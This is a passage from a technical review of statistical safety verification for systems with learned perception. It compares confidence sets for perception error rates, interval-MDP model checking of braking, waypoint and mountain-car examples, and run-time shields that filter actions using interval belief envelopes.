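| 2 | ō | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

In state 1, the probability of ō is between 0.10 and 0.30, so the probability of o must be between 0.70 and 0.90. The same reasoning gives 0.20 to 0.40 in state 2. Tightening the intervals this way doesn't lower the confidence, because the true row sums to one and the tightening removes only rows that don't.

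The tighter limits can change what a shield allows. Suppose the belief in state 1 is 0.5, the network outputs o, and an action is safe only in state 1. The new belief in state 1 lies between 0.565 and 0.905 with the original intervals, and between 0.636 and 0.818 with the tightened ones. A shield with β = 0.6 would block the action in the first case and allow it in the second.

Tightening may not narrow intervals that come directly from counts, however. The intervals in the example can't be Clopper–Pearson intervals with equal allowances, since those would be mirror images and would leave nothing to tighten. More outputs don't necessarily help. Suppose 100 images of one state produce three outputs 90, 8 and 2 times. The separate 95% intervals are 0.824–0.951, 0.035–0.152 and 0.002–0.070. The upper limits of the two rarer outputs sum to 0.222, which gives the common output a lower limit of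 0.778, but its own interval already has a higher one, 0.824. The other limits don't change either. Tightening is more useful when the intervals come from different sources, for example if an engineer sets some of the limits by hand.

The requirement that the probabilities in a row sum to 1 excludes many combinations of values, even when it doesn't narrow any single interval. The three upper limits in this row sum to 1.173, so at least one probability must lie below its upper limit. This can tighten the bounds from calculations that use the whole row.

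### Other shapes of confidence set

Separate intervals for the probabilities in a row form a box, and the requirement that the row sums to one restricts the set to a slice of that box. Other shapes are possible, and they differ in their assumptions, their width and how difficult they make later calculations. For the row with counts of 90, 8 and 2, the table shows the interval each method implies for the probability of the most frequent output when the whole row has a nominal confidence (or posterior probability) of 95%.

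| Confidence set | Range for the output seen 90 times | Basis of the 95% | Later calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson with union bound | 0.806 to 0.959 | valid at any sample size | linear |
| Hoeffding with union bound | 0.745 to 1 | valid at any sample size | linear |
| L1 ball | 0.745 to 1 | valid at any sample size | linear |
| Joint chi-squared region | 0.803 to 0.952 | approximate | convex, with curved limits |
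| Bayesian intervals, uniform prior | 0.797 to 0.947 | depends on the prior | linear |

**Hoeffding intervals** use a 1963 inequality that applies to averages of any independent quantities between 0 and 1. The half-width for one entry is √(ln(2/α)/(2n)), which is 0.136 for 100 images at the 95% level. The formula is simple and convenient in proofs, but it doesn't account for how little counts vary when a rate is near 0 or 1, so it requires far more images when errors are rare. To reach an upper limit of 1% after seeing no mistakes, a team would need about 18,400 images with Hoeffding intervals and 368 with Clopper–Pearson. Later calculations are equally easy with either, so a team that has the counts has little reason to prefer Hoeffding intervals.

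**An L1 ball** limits the total error of a row, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the measured and true probabilities. Its radius follows from Hoeffding's inequality. Half the total error equals the largest error for any group of outputs taken together. A row with m outputs has 2^m − 2 groups to consider, leaving out the empty group and the group of all outputs. Applying the one-sided inequality to each group and adding the failure probabilities gives a radius of

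ε = √(2 · ln((2^m − 2)/α)/n).

With three outputs and 100 images, ε is 0.309. A single entry can be wrong by at most half of this, or 0.155, and the ball contains exactly the same rows as the Hoeffding box. With 16 outputs, a single entry can be wrong by 0.265 in the ball but only by 0.180 in the box. The ball is tighter, however, for rows with many fairly common outputs. If all 16 outputs appear about equally often, the box allows about 0.72 of the total probability to move between outputs, while the ball allows only 0.265. The worst case in the ball is also easy to find, by moving up to ε/2 of the probability from the least harmful outputs to the most harmful one.

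**Joint multinomial regions** test whole rows at once, much as Clopper and Pearson tested single rates. A common version keeps every row p for which

n · Σ (measured rate − p(o))² / p(o)

is at most a threshold from the chi-squared distribution, which is 5.99 for three outputs at the 95% level. If one entry is held fixed and the others are free to vary, the condition reduces to the Wilson formula with z² = 5.99. This gives the range of 0.803 to 0.952 in the table, slightly narrower than the Clopper–Pearson range. But the threshold is an approximation for large counts, and this row includes an output with a count of 2. It is possible to use exact tests instead, at a much higher computational cost. The limits on the region are curved, so later calculations need convex optimisation instead of linear programming, the standard method for problems with straight-line limits.

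A joint region can give a wider range for a single entry than separate intervals do. For 16 outputs, the threshold rises to 25.0, and the range for an entry observed 90 times out of 100 becomes 0.66 to 0.98. Separate Wilson intervals with a union bound over the row would give 0.78 to 0.96. The joint region is wider because it also bounds combinations of errors across all the outputs.

**Bayesian credible sets** come from updating a prior distribution over possible rows with the counts, which gives an actual probability that the true row lies in the set. *On the Estimation of Confidence Intervals for Binomial Population Proportions in Astronomy* (2010) argues for Bayesian intervals partly because Clopper–Pearson coverage is far above the stated level in small samples. In *Construction of Confidence Intervals*, a Bayesian interval made of the most probable rates had a better combination of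 coverage and length than the Wilson and textbook intervals with 100 samples.

Good average coverage doesn't guarantee coverage for every true rate. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* found that Jeffreys intervals (Bayesian intervals with a particular prior) have coverage closest to the stated level on average, but zero coverage for some rates. For example, when the true rate is zero, the count is always zero, and the standard formula gives a lower limit slightly above zero, so the interval never contains the true rate.

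The prior also has more influence in a row with many outputs. Peper and colleagues use a Dirichlet distribution, the standard choice for whole rows, when they compare an existing model with data from a new environment. Their prior adds one imaginary image to the count of each output. With three outputs, a measured rate of 90 out of 100 gives a posterior mean of 91/103, or 0.88. With the 11 outputs of their simulated mountain car, the same count would give 91/111, or 0.82. The posterior probability that a whole row lies inside a given box has no simple formula, so they draw many random rows from the distribution and estimate it from the fraction that fall inside.

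The shape of the confidence set matters less for a run-time shield than for a model checker. When an output o arrives, the belief update uses only Z(o|s) for each state s, which is one entry per row. Scarbro and Mangal also let the kernel vary within the confidence set from step to step, so their update depends only on the range of each entry, not on how the entries of a row vary together. It is hard to make those ranges narrower than Clopper–Pearson intervals without giving up guaranteed coverage. A model checker has to consider every output that could arrive next, so it uses the whole row and can benefit from a limit on the row's total error. Existing tools still make the box easier to use. Cleaveland and colleagues, for example, could rely on PRISM's built-in support for transition probabilities given as intervals.

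## Checking a system in advance with interval models

A confidence set describes only the perception network. To find out whether a car or an aircraft is safe, a team has to combine the confidence set with models of the controller and the vehicle's motion. The result is an interval MDP, a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities are given as intervals. Before the system is used, a model checker can calculate the lowest probability of safety that any kernel in the confidence set allows.

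### Combining perception, controller and motion

Suppose a car drives towards an obstacle at 10 metres per second. Once a second, a detector outputs "obstacle" or "no obstacle". The controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared if the output is "obstacle" and otherwise keeps its speed. The state consists of the distance and the speed. If the car is 30 metres away and brakes, one second later it will be 22.5 metres away, moving at 5 metres per second. If it doesn't brake, it will be 20 metres away, still moving at 10 metres per second. If the detection probability at 30 metres lies between 0.70 and 0.90, the interval MDP has a transition to the state at 22.5 metres with probability 0.70–0.90 and one to the state at 20 metres with probability 0.10–0.30.

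In general, the probability of moving from s to s′ is the sum of Z(o|s) over all outputs o that lead the controller to move the system from s to s′. Adding the lower limits for those outputs gives a lower limit for the transition, and adding the upper limits gives an upper one. (The requirement that the row sums to one may then tighten both.)

Cleaveland and colleagues combine an interval model of perception with an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) for the rest of the system. In Peper and colleagues' interval MDP, each state pairs the system's true state with the network's estimate. The estimate is random, with intervals on its probabilities, while the controller and the motion follow known rules.

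Bins make the car's motion harder to model, because the model doesn't record where in a bin the car is. Suppose the bins are 5 metres wide and the car is in the bin from 30 to 35 metres. After a second of braking it is between 22.5 and 27.5 metres away, a range that covers parts of two bins. No data can provide a probability for each bin, because which one the car reaches depends on its exact starting distance. The model therefore lists both bins as possible and leaves the choice open. A rule that makes all such choices is called a scheduler, or an adversary if it always makes the most harmful one.

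Peper and colleagues find the possible bins automatically. For every pair of a state tile and an estimate tile, their algorithm applies the controller and the equations of motion at the corners of the tiles and records the smallest and largest movement. Every tile the system could reach with a movement in that range becomes a possible successor. Checking only the corners is enough if the movement changes steadily across a tile. But in one of their two test systems, the controller is a neural network that chooses among three throttle settings. It could choose one setting at every corner of a tile and another in the middle, which the check would miss. The finished models covered all the real trajectories the team compared them with, which suggests that such misses are rare.

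### Finding the worst probability

The model checker works backwards from the end of the run. Let V_k(s) be the lowest probability of staying safe for k more steps from state s. It is 0 for every failure state, and V_0(s) is 1 for every other state. For the remaining cases,

V_k(s) = the minimum of Σ_s′ p(s′) · V_(k−1)(s′),

where the minimum is over all the open choices in s and, for each choice, over all the rows p that lie within the intervals and sum to one.

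Finding the worst row p is simple. First give every successor state its lower limit. Then hand out the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous successor, and fill each one to its upper limit before moving on to the next. Suppose a state has three successors:

| Successor | Probability of staying safe from there | Interval | Lower limit first | Worst row | Best row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
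| A | 0.20 | 0.05–0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.15–0.35 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.55–0.75 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The lower limits add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 to hand out. Successor A can take 0.10 before it reaches its upper limit, and the other 0.15 goes to B. The lowest probability of safety is then

0.15 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.7625.

B gets only 0.30, although its upper limit is 0.35, because the probabilities must sum to 1 and C must get at least its lower limit. Assigning the 0.25 in the opposite order gives the best row and a probability of 0.8625. Using the midpoints of the intervals would give 0.8125.

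The procedure always finds the minimum. The result could fall further only by moving probability from a safer successor to a more dangerous one without breaking a limit, and no such move is left when the procedure ends. The checker repeats this for every state and every step. The same calculation with the best rows and the most favourable choices gives the highest probability of safety, so the output is a range.

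This is fast because the checker treats each state separately. FACT, the tool in the TaxiNet study, instead used a single value for each unknown rate throughout its formula, and it couldn't get beyond three moves in two hours. But treating states separately can make the bound lower than necessary. In the braking example, the detector may be equally good at 30 metres whatever the car's speed. The interval MDP has a separate state for each speed, so the checker may use a detection probability of 0.70 for the fast car and 0.90 for the slow one in the same calculation, although no single kernel gives both. The bound remains valid because the true kernel is still among the possibilities. Treating states separately doesn't lower the bound in a system where missing the obstacle never helps, because the worst case there is the lowest detection rate in every state.

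### A bin's average and the points inside it

Each interval also has to contain the true detection rate at every distance in its bin, and counts alone don't ensure this. Suppose the true rate falls from 0.90 at 20 metres to 0.70 at 30 metres, and a team treats this range as one bin. It collects 10,000 images spread evenly over the bin, and the detector finds the obstacle in about 81.4% of them. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.806–0.821. This is a good interval for the average rate over the bin, but the rate at 30 metres is far below the interval. More images would only narrow the interval around the average.

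The difference matters if the car tends to be at a particular place in the bin when it needs the detector. If its only chance to brake in time comes at 30 metres, it will avoid a collision with probability 0.70, but the model's lower bound on that probability is 0.806.

To correct for this, Cleaveland and colleagues fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, to the detection results as a function of distance. They then widen each bin's interval by the amount the curve changes across that bin. In the example, the curve changes by 0.20, so the interval grows to 0.606–1.

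This works because a bin's average always lies between the lowest and highest rates in the bin, so the rate at any point differs from the average by at most the difference between those two rates. If the original interval contains the average, and the fitted curve changes by at least as much as the true rate does, the enlarged interval contains the true rate at every point in the bin.

Narrower bins need less enlargement but contain fewer images. The table continues the example with a logistic curve between the two rates. It gives intervals for the bin that ends at 30 metres, where the true rate is 0.70.

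| Bin width | From counts, 1,000 images per metre | Enlarged, 1,000 images per metre | Enlarged, 20 images per metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.806–0.821 | 0.606–1 | 0.554–1 |
| 5 m | 0.752–0.775 | 0.631–0.896 | 0.543–0.961 |
| 1 m | 0.685–0.742 | 0.657–0.769 | 0.430–0.909 |

Only the 1-metre bin has an interval that contains 0.70 without enlargement, but all the bins do with it. The 1-metre bin, the narrowest, gives the most useful lower limit when there are plenty of images. When there are only 20 images per metre, its lower limit is much worse than those of the wider bins, so no single bin width is best for every dataset.

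Because of the enlargement, improving precision also takes more images. To halve both sources of width, a team has to make the bins half as wide and put four times as many images in each, which takes eight times as many images in total. If the rate didn't vary with distance, four times as many would be enough.

### The theorem and its assumption

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with at least the chosen confidence λ, every enlarged interval contains the true detection rates at all distances in its bin. They also prove that when this holds, the real system's probability of safety lies between the lowest and highest values that the model checker finds.

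A footnote adds the assumption that the fitted curve changes by at least as much as the true rate in every bin. This is a strong assumption, because a logistic curve only rises or only falls, smoothly, while a detector could have a blind spot between 12 and 14 metres where the obstacle fills the picture in an unfamiliar way. The curve would miss the resulting dip in the true rate, and a bin containing the dip would get too little enlargement. The curve may also be too flat by chance because it is fitted to a finite dataset, and λ doesn't account for this.

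Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) state in the abstract of the conference version, *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Model Checking*, that the models are conservative "with a user-specified probability". The user chooses the probability that the intervals contain the bin averages, but nobody has specified the probability that the fitted curve is steep enough.

Some assumption of this kind is hard to avoid, since a team can't collect enough images at every distance. An engineer could instead set a limit by hand on how much the rate may change per metre. They could also compare the fitted curve with the counts in much narrower bins, which would reveal a wide dip but could miss a narrow one.

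### The braking study

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on automatic braking, first with a synthetic detector and then with YOLO11, an object detector, in the CARLA driving simulator. The synthetic detector is a useful first test because the researchers set its true detection rates, so they can know whether the assumption about the curve holds. They can only estimate those rates for YOLO11.

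The team built the YOLO11 model from 181,000 data points collected in 500 simulated drives, an average of 362 per drive. Images from the same drive are not independent. The team then ran 500 more drives to measure how often the whole system was safe, and the car crashed in 330 of them.

The paper gives an interval of 0.62–0.70 and labels it as the chance of a collision. The label is correct, because 330 out of 500 is 0.66 and the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval around it rounds to these limits. The probability of avoiding a collision is therefore about 0.34, with an interval of 0.30–0.38, and a model's safety bounds should be compared with this second interval. A model that put the probability of safety between 0.6 and 0.7 would appear to agree with the printed interval, but its estimate would be far too high.

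Whether a model's range contains 0.34 is a fair test of the method, but wide ranges pass it easily, and a range from 0 to 1 would pass with any detector. The range also has to be narrow, and the two sources of width make that harder when the bins are very wide or very narrow. If a model without enlargement misses 0.34, variation within the bins is one possible cause, and repeating the calculation with narrower bins would help to show whether it is the actual cause.

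This system crashes in two thirds of its drives, so results on it can't show that the method can certify a safe car. No sound method could give it a lower bound much above 0.34 on the probability of driving without a crash. For a car that crashes in one drive out of 10,000, even a slightly loose bound could make it impossible to tell an acceptable risk from an unacceptable one.

### A guarantee inside a guarantee

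Peper and colleagues express the result of such a check as one probability inside another. Let p be the lowest probability of safety that the model checker finds. In words, the guarantee is that, with confidence λ in the dataset, a run of the real system is safe with probability at least p. In symbols,

Pr over datasets [ Pr over runs (the run is safe) ≥ p ] ≥ λ.

(The paper writes 1 − β for p and 1 − α for λ.)

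The proof is short. With probability at least λ, the dataset produces intervals that contain all the true rates. The real system is then one of the systems that the checker considered. Since p is the minimum probability of safety over all of them, the real system is safe with probability at least p. The proof does not cover the remaining cases, so it treats the bound as wrong in all of them.

A higher λ requires wider intervals, which give the checker more harmful rows to choose from and so lower p. The guarantee applies to a value of λ fixed in advance, so a team can't try many values and report whichever pair of λ and p looks best.

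The theorem assumes that the intervals contain all the true rates with confidence λ. The paper's algorithm doesn't quite guarantee this, because its stated confidence applies to each row separately. One of the paper's models has 576 rows, and at a stated confidence of 95%, up to 29 of them could be expected to have intervals that miss the true rates. Intervals wide enough to cover the whole model with that confidence would give lower verified bounds.

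The algorithm also does not enlarge the intervals to account for variation within a tile. This probably has a small effect in the 576-row model, where the variance of the estimates changes by at most about 0.2 across a tile but ranges from 0.5 to 4 over the whole area. The omission could matter more for a system that uses a camera, because a camera image can change much more abruptly.

### The waypoint system

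The 576-row model describes a simulated agent that has to reach a waypoint at (10, 10) in a 12-by-12 area. The agent knows its own position but receives noisy estimates of the waypoint's position, and the noise decreases as the agent gets closer. It moves at most 0.7 units per step. A run succeeds if the agent comes within 2 units of the waypoint in fewer than 100 steps without hitting the barriers at x = 12 and y = 12.

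Peper and colleagues divided the area into tiles with sides of 0.5 units and collected 200 estimates in each, or 115,200 in total. Building the model, which had roughly 16,000 transitions, took about two minutes. They then computed lower bounds for ten starting positions at a stated confidence of 95%. The bound was 0.691 from the far corner at (0, 0) and 0.793 from (5, 5). The highest bound was 0.843, from (7.5, 7.5), the starting position closest to the waypoint.

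The agent does far better than this in simulation. In each of four sets of runs under the original conditions, the success rate was 1.000, with a 99% interval of 0.9947–1, which is what 1,000 runs without a failure would produce. The paper gives a model range of 0.584–1 for that comparison, which contains the measured rate.

A test of different tile sizes produced much larger differences:

| Tile side | Lower bound on success | Checking time |
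|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.036 | 7.8 s |
| 0.8 | 0.067 | 13.8 s |
| 0.75 | 0.695 | 15.4 s |
| 0.5 | 0.9998 | 15.4 s |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the earlier result of 0.691 to 0.843, which came from a model with the same tile size and stated confidence. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the test may have used another starting position or noise level. Reducing the tile size from 0.8 to 0.75 multiplied the bound by ten, which suggests that the result depends partly on how the tiles line up with the agent's steps and the target area. A bound from a single tile size is therefore weak evidence about how safe the agent is, since a low value may only mean that the tiles are too large.

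### The mountain car

The second system is the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. A vision network estimates the car's position from a noisy picture, and the controller uses this estimate and the true velocity. The goal is to reach a position of at least 0.45 within 200 steps. Peper and colleagues used 1,008 tiles with 100 images each, and building the model took about five minutes.

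They give a lower bound of 0.9991 for two starting states, position 0.2 with velocity 0.07 and position 0.3 with velocity 0.06. The maximum velocity in the problem is 0.07, so in both cases the car is already moving fast up the last slope.

These bounds provide almost no evidence about the vision network. In the standard version of the problem, the throttle can change the velocity by only 0.001 per step. Even under constant full reverse throttle, the car reaches position 0.453 after four steps from the first state and 0.466 after three from the second. It would succeed from either state even if every position estimate were wrong.

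A start at rest near the bottom of the valley would be a demanding test, because the car then needs a long series of correct throttle decisions. The paper gives no bound for such a start. It acknowledges that systems like the mountain car are hard to verify because the motion and the controller are nonlinear.

### How loose the bounds become

The main objection to interval models is that their bounds can be too loose to use. Peper and colleagues describe their bounds as "tight yet rigorous", but a bound of 0.69 is loose for an agent that succeeds in almost every run.

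The intervals cause part of the looseness, and their effect grows with the length of the run. If the probability of a fatal error at each step is between 0.001 and 0.005, the probability of surviving 100 steps is between 0.61 and 0.90. More data would narrow this range.

More data wouldn't remove the part that comes from the tiles. Suppose an agent moves 0.4 units per step through tiles that are 1 unit wide. It leaves each tile after at most three steps. But in the model, the agent could be anywhere in the tile, however long it has been there. Staying in the same tile is therefore always a possible outcome, so the checker can keep the agent there until time runs out and count the run as a failure. Peper and colleagues measured how many of the transitions in their models also occur in the real system, and the overlap was only about 0.2. Since the models covered all the real behaviour they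 were compared with, they contained roughly five transitions for every real one.

Smaller tiles reduce this freedom but make the model larger. Halving the tile size gives four times as many tiles in two dimensions and 64 times as many in six. In *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021) identified the open choices as a major reason why such models are hard to scale. They also called these choices a prerequisite for provable conservatism, so a team can't remove them and keep the proof.

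Peper and colleagues reply that the theory isn't limited to small systems and that better ways of dividing the state space should help. They suggest adaptive tiling, which would use small tiles only where they matter. They also propose replacing the separate estimates for each tile with a continuous model of the errors, such as a Gaussian process, so that images from one tile can inform the estimates for neighbouring tiles. Both proposals are reasonable, but the paper doesn't test them. A continuous model would also bring back an assumption about how smoothly the error rates vary, much like the one behind the logistic curve.

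A simpler alternative is to run the whole system many times and count the failures. For the waypoint agent, 1,000 runs without a failure gave a lower limit of 0.9947 on the probability of avoiding failure, while the interval model used 115,200 estimates and gave bounds of 0.691 to 0.843 for the ten starting positions. For the braking car, 500 drives put the probability of safety between 0.30 and 0.38. Direct testing is the better choice for a finished system that the team can easily run under realistic conditions.

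An interval model is more useful when the system is still changing. If engineers replace the braking rule, they can check the new one using the detector's existing intervals, without collecting more images. If they relied on test drives, they would have to repeat them all. The model also gives a bound for every starting state in it, including dangerous ones that a test driver would avoid. These advantages matter only if the bound is high enough to act on. Of the published waypoint bounds, only the unexplained 0.9998 from the tile-size test would meet a requirement of 0.99. The bounds for the ten starting positions would not, even though the agent succeeded in nearly every simulated run.

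## Filtering actions at run time with interval beliefs

A model checker has to account for every output the network might produce during a run. A shield works during the run and uses the outputs so far to let the system move when the evidence is good and stop it when the evidence is poor. Scarbro and Mangal built such a shield for an interval POMDP, a model that here has exact transition probabilities but only a confidence set for the observation kernel.

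### From perfect sight to a range of beliefs

The construction starts with a shield for a system that always knows its true state. The designers choose a set C of safe states in which every state has at least one action that keeps the system in C with a probability of at least γ. Control theorists call C a probabilistic controlled invariant set. The actions that meet this threshold are the state's allowed actions. For example, if an aircraft is at the right edge of the taxiway and points right, turning left may be allowed while going straight is not. In the benchmark models γ is 1, so an allowed action never takes the system out of C.

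The real system has only a belief about its state, so an action's score is the total probability that the belief assigns to states that allow the action. Each kernel in the confidence set gives its own belief and score. The shield allows the action if the lowest of these scores is at least β.

The shield uses the worst belief for each action separately, so it can block every action and leave a run stuck. Suppose a vehicle can pass an obstacle on the left, which is safe only in state 1, or on the right, which is safe only in state 2. If the belief in state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, both actions have a lowest score of 0.4, and a shield with β = 0.5 blocks them both. Any belief in that range would give at least one action a score of 0.5 or more, but the interval doesn't determine which one.

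### A two-state example

Scarbro and Mangal's worked example uses the small table from the discussion of row sums. After tightening, the network produces output o with a probability of 0.7–0.9 in state 1 and 0.2–0.4 in state 2, and the state never changes. Suppose earlier outputs have left the belief in state 1 between 0.4 and 0.6, and the network now outputs o. Write b for the old belief in state 1, and w₁ and w₂ for the probabilities of o in the two states. The new belief in state 1 is

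b′ = b·w₁ / (b·w₁ + (1 − b)·w₂).

This rises with b and w₁ and falls with w₂, so the extremes are at the ends of the ranges:

lowest: 0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28/0.52 = 0.538

highest: 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.54/0.62 = 0.871.

If an action is allowed only in state 1, the shield admits it when β is at most 0.538 and blocks it when β is 0.6. Observing o a second time would raise the range for the probability of state 1 to 0.671–0.968, and the shield with β = 0.6 would then admit the action.

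### Why the exact set is hard to store

With two states, two numbers describe the whole range of beliefs. The TaxiNet model has 16 states, so its possible beliefs form a region in 15 dimensions. A shield could find the lowest score by checking the corners of this region, but each update can turn one corner into as many as 2^16, or 65,536, candidates for new ones, because every state's emission probability can be at its lower or upper limit. Most of these candidates lie inside the new region, but the number of real corners can still grow exponentially with the length of the run.

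Junges, Torfah and Seshia met the same difficulty in a related problem in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (2021). In their example, a landing aircraft tracks a maintenance vehicle that may cross the runway. The perception errors have known probabilities, but the vehicle's decisions don't, so a monitor has to track one belief for each way the vehicle might behave. They proved that the memory needed can grow exponentially. Keeping only the corners of the convex hull, the smallest convex region containing the beliefs, made the monitor faster in practice, but the memory needed can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

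Another reason not to store the exact set, according to Scarbro and Mangal, is that it can become non-convex. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and linear programming relies on convexity. They argue that a single update can make a convex set non-convex, because it multiplies two uncertain quantities and then divides by an uncertain total.

The set of possible beliefs can become non-convex if one unknown kernel applies to the whole run. If only one entry, z, is unknown, then after two steps the weight of one state may contain z² and the weight of another may contain z. The possible beliefs then lie on a curve, and the midpoint between two of them usually isn't on it. But Scarbro and Mangal's shield lets the kernel change at every step, so a convex set of beliefs stays convex. Any point on the line segment between two possible new beliefs can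 be produced from a suitable mixture of the two old beliefs, with each state's emission probability set to a weighted average of the two values used before. That average still lies in the state's interval, so the point belongs to the set. The obstacle for this shield is therefore the number of corners of the set rather than non-convexity.

### One update of the envelope

The shield stores a belief envelope instead of the exact set. The envelope is a simpler region that contains the set. In the experiments, it limits the belief in each state from below and above and requires the beliefs to sum to one. After each action and output, the shield computes new limits by linear programming, so it has to express three parts of the belief update in linear form.

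The predicted probability y(s) of each state s after the action is already linear in the old beliefs, because it is their sum weighted by known transition probabilities.

The next part multiplies y(s) by the emission probability w(s) to give the weight u(s). Both factors are uncertain, and a linear program can't contain a product of two unknowns. The shield therefore uses a standard replacement called the McCormick relaxation, which bounds the product with four linear inequalities. If y lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and w between 0.7 and 0.9, they are

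u ≥ 0.7y + 0.4w − 0.28

u ≥ 0.9y + 0.6w − 0.54

u ≤ 0.9y + 0.4w − 0.36

u ≤ 0.7y + 0.6w − 0.42.

The first inequality comes from multiplying out (y − 0.4)(w − 0.7) ≥ 0, and the others follow similarly. For y = 0.5 and w = 0.8, the true product is 0.40, and the inequalities allow values from 0.39 to 0.41.

This has no effect on the result here, because w is also a variable in the program and w(s) appears only in the product for its own state. When y is 0.5, the true product ranges from 0.35 to 0.45 depending on w, and the four inequalities together allow exactly the same range. The program could omit w and use 0.7y ≤ u ≤ 0.9y instead.

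The Charnes–Cooper transformation handles the last part, the division that makes the beliefs sum to one, by rescaling the weights. At the lowest point of the two-state example, the weights are 0.28 and 0.24, which total 0.52. Multiplying both by 1/0.52 gives the new beliefs, 0.538 and 0.462. The transformation makes the scale factor a variable and requires the rescaled weights to sum to one. The objective is then a single rescaled weight, so the problem is linear and has the same optimum as before.

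Computing each new limit takes one linear program. The TaxiNet model needs 32 of these programs per update, two for each state, and each program has roughly 64 to 80 variables. A smaller program then finds the lowest score of each action over the new envelope.

The envelope is loose because it limits each state's probability separately and ignores how the probabilities vary together. Suppose there are four states and the exact set of beliefs is the line segment between (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4). The probabilities of states 1 and 2 always add up to 0.5. The envelope only limits each state to between 0.1 and 0.4, so it also contains the belief (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4). An action allowed in states 1 and 2 then gets a score of 0.2 instead of 0.5. The next update starts from the enlarged region, so the looseness can build up.

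Scarbro and Mangal note that more detailed shapes would be tighter but slower to compute. A good candidate is a direct limit on the total belief in the states that allow each action, which is the number the shield needs. This would take only one more program per action.

A shield can also avoid the envelope by putting all the steps so far into one linear program and dividing at the end, because the division only rescales the weights. After 20 steps with 16 states, that program would have 336 weights, and it would give the exact lowest score for a kernel that can change at every step. Junges and colleagues handled their problem in a similar way, by expanding the model along the observed history and giving it to a model checker, which takes polynomial time instead of exponential. The shield's program would keep growing during a long run, but it could start from an envelope computed some steps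 earlier.

### One unknown kernel or a new one at every step

The confidence set can mean either that the network has a single fixed kernel, which the team doesn't know, or that the kernel can change at every step as long as it stays in the set.

The range of possible beliefs can depend on whether the kernel is fixed or can change between steps. In the two-state example, if the starting belief is 0.4–0.6 and the network outputs o and then ō, the belief in state 1 ends up between 0.200 and 0.663 with a fixed kernel, and between 0.127 and 0.771 with one that can change. The lower limit of 0.127 requires o to have a probability of 0.7 in state 1 at the first step and 0.9 at the second, and no single kernel has both values. If the network had output o twice, both assumptions would have given the same range, because the worst values would have been the same at both steps.

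Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, studied this distinction in general. In their example of a delivery drone, a dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, while wind changes the probability from moment to moment. Earlier work had shown that both assumptions lead to the same optimal value in an ordinary interval MDP, where the state is visible and each state and action has its own intervals. Bovy and colleagues proved that the two values can differ when the state is hidden. In a small example, the best guaranteed reward is 66⅔ with fixed probabilities and 65½ with changing ones. The values differ because a decision-maker that cannot see the state relies on memory, and changing probabilities can also depend on the history.

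Scarbro and Mangal chose the changing kernel because it is more general. A constant kernel is a special case of a changing one, so the guarantee covers both. The choice also makes the present form of the calculation possible, because with a fixed kernel the shield would have to store which kernels could have produced which beliefs, and an envelope of beliefs doesn't contain that information.

A changing kernel also protects against changes in light or weather, but only while the rates stay inside the intervals. The width of the intervals depends on the number of test images, not on how much the light changes, so a team that collects more images gets narrower intervals and less of this protection.

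Allowing the kernel to change at every step lowers the envelope's scores relatively little in the one system where Scarbro and Mangal measured the effect. In 200 TaxiNet runs, they compared the envelope's lowest scores with the lowest scores among randomly sampled beliefs. One sampler kept the same kernel for the whole run, and the other drew a new one at every step. On average, the envelope's score for an action was 0.063 below the fixed-kernel sample and 0.048 below the changing-kernel sample. The difference of 0.015, about a quarter of the 0.063 gap, is an estimate of how much the score drops because the kernel is allowed to change.

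Random sampling rarely finds the worst belief, because nearly every emission probability would have to be at the worse end of its interval. The true gaps are therefore probably smaller than the measured ones. Some measured gaps were also much larger than the averages. The paper gives a combined figure for each run, probably the largest gap in the run. Even against the changing-kernel sample, this figure was 0.98 or more in about a tenth of the runs. In those runs, the envelope gave a score near zero to an action that looked almost certainly safe under every sampled belief.

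### Earlier work on uncertain POMDPs

Earlier research on POMDPs with interval probabilities mostly aimed to analyse or design a controller in advance. *Verification of Uncertain POMDPs Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) allows intervals on both transitions and observations, but it works out the method for transitions and describes the extension to observations as straightforward. The survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) lists dynamic programming, convex optimisation and value iteration as ways to compute a controller for such models.

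*Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization* (2020) finds a controller that meets its requirement for every probability in the intervals. The controller chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current output. The method places its intervals on transition probabilities, but Bovy and colleagues show how to rewrite uncertain observations as uncertain transitions. The method also requires every lower limit to be above zero, which is a bigger obstacle for learned perception because the Clopper–Pearson interval starts at zero for any output that never appears in a state's test images.

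*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) starts from a finished controller and a required level of performance, and calculates how far the observation kernel can deviate before the controller might miss that level. A team could compare this tolerance with the width of its intervals to decide whether it needs more images.

A shield can work with any controller that chooses among the actions the shield allows, including a neural network trained by trial and error. The shield also uses the actual history, so it doesn't need to plan for every history in advance.

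### The two guarantees

Scarbro and Mangal prove one theorem about a single action and another about a whole run. The first assumes that the true kernel lies in the confidence set. Under that assumption, every action the shield admits has a probability of at least β, given the history, of being allowed in the true state. The proof shows step by step that the envelope always contains the belief computed from the true kernel. The lowest score over the envelope therefore can't be higher than the score under that belief, so if the lowest score is at least β, the score under the true kernel's belief is too.

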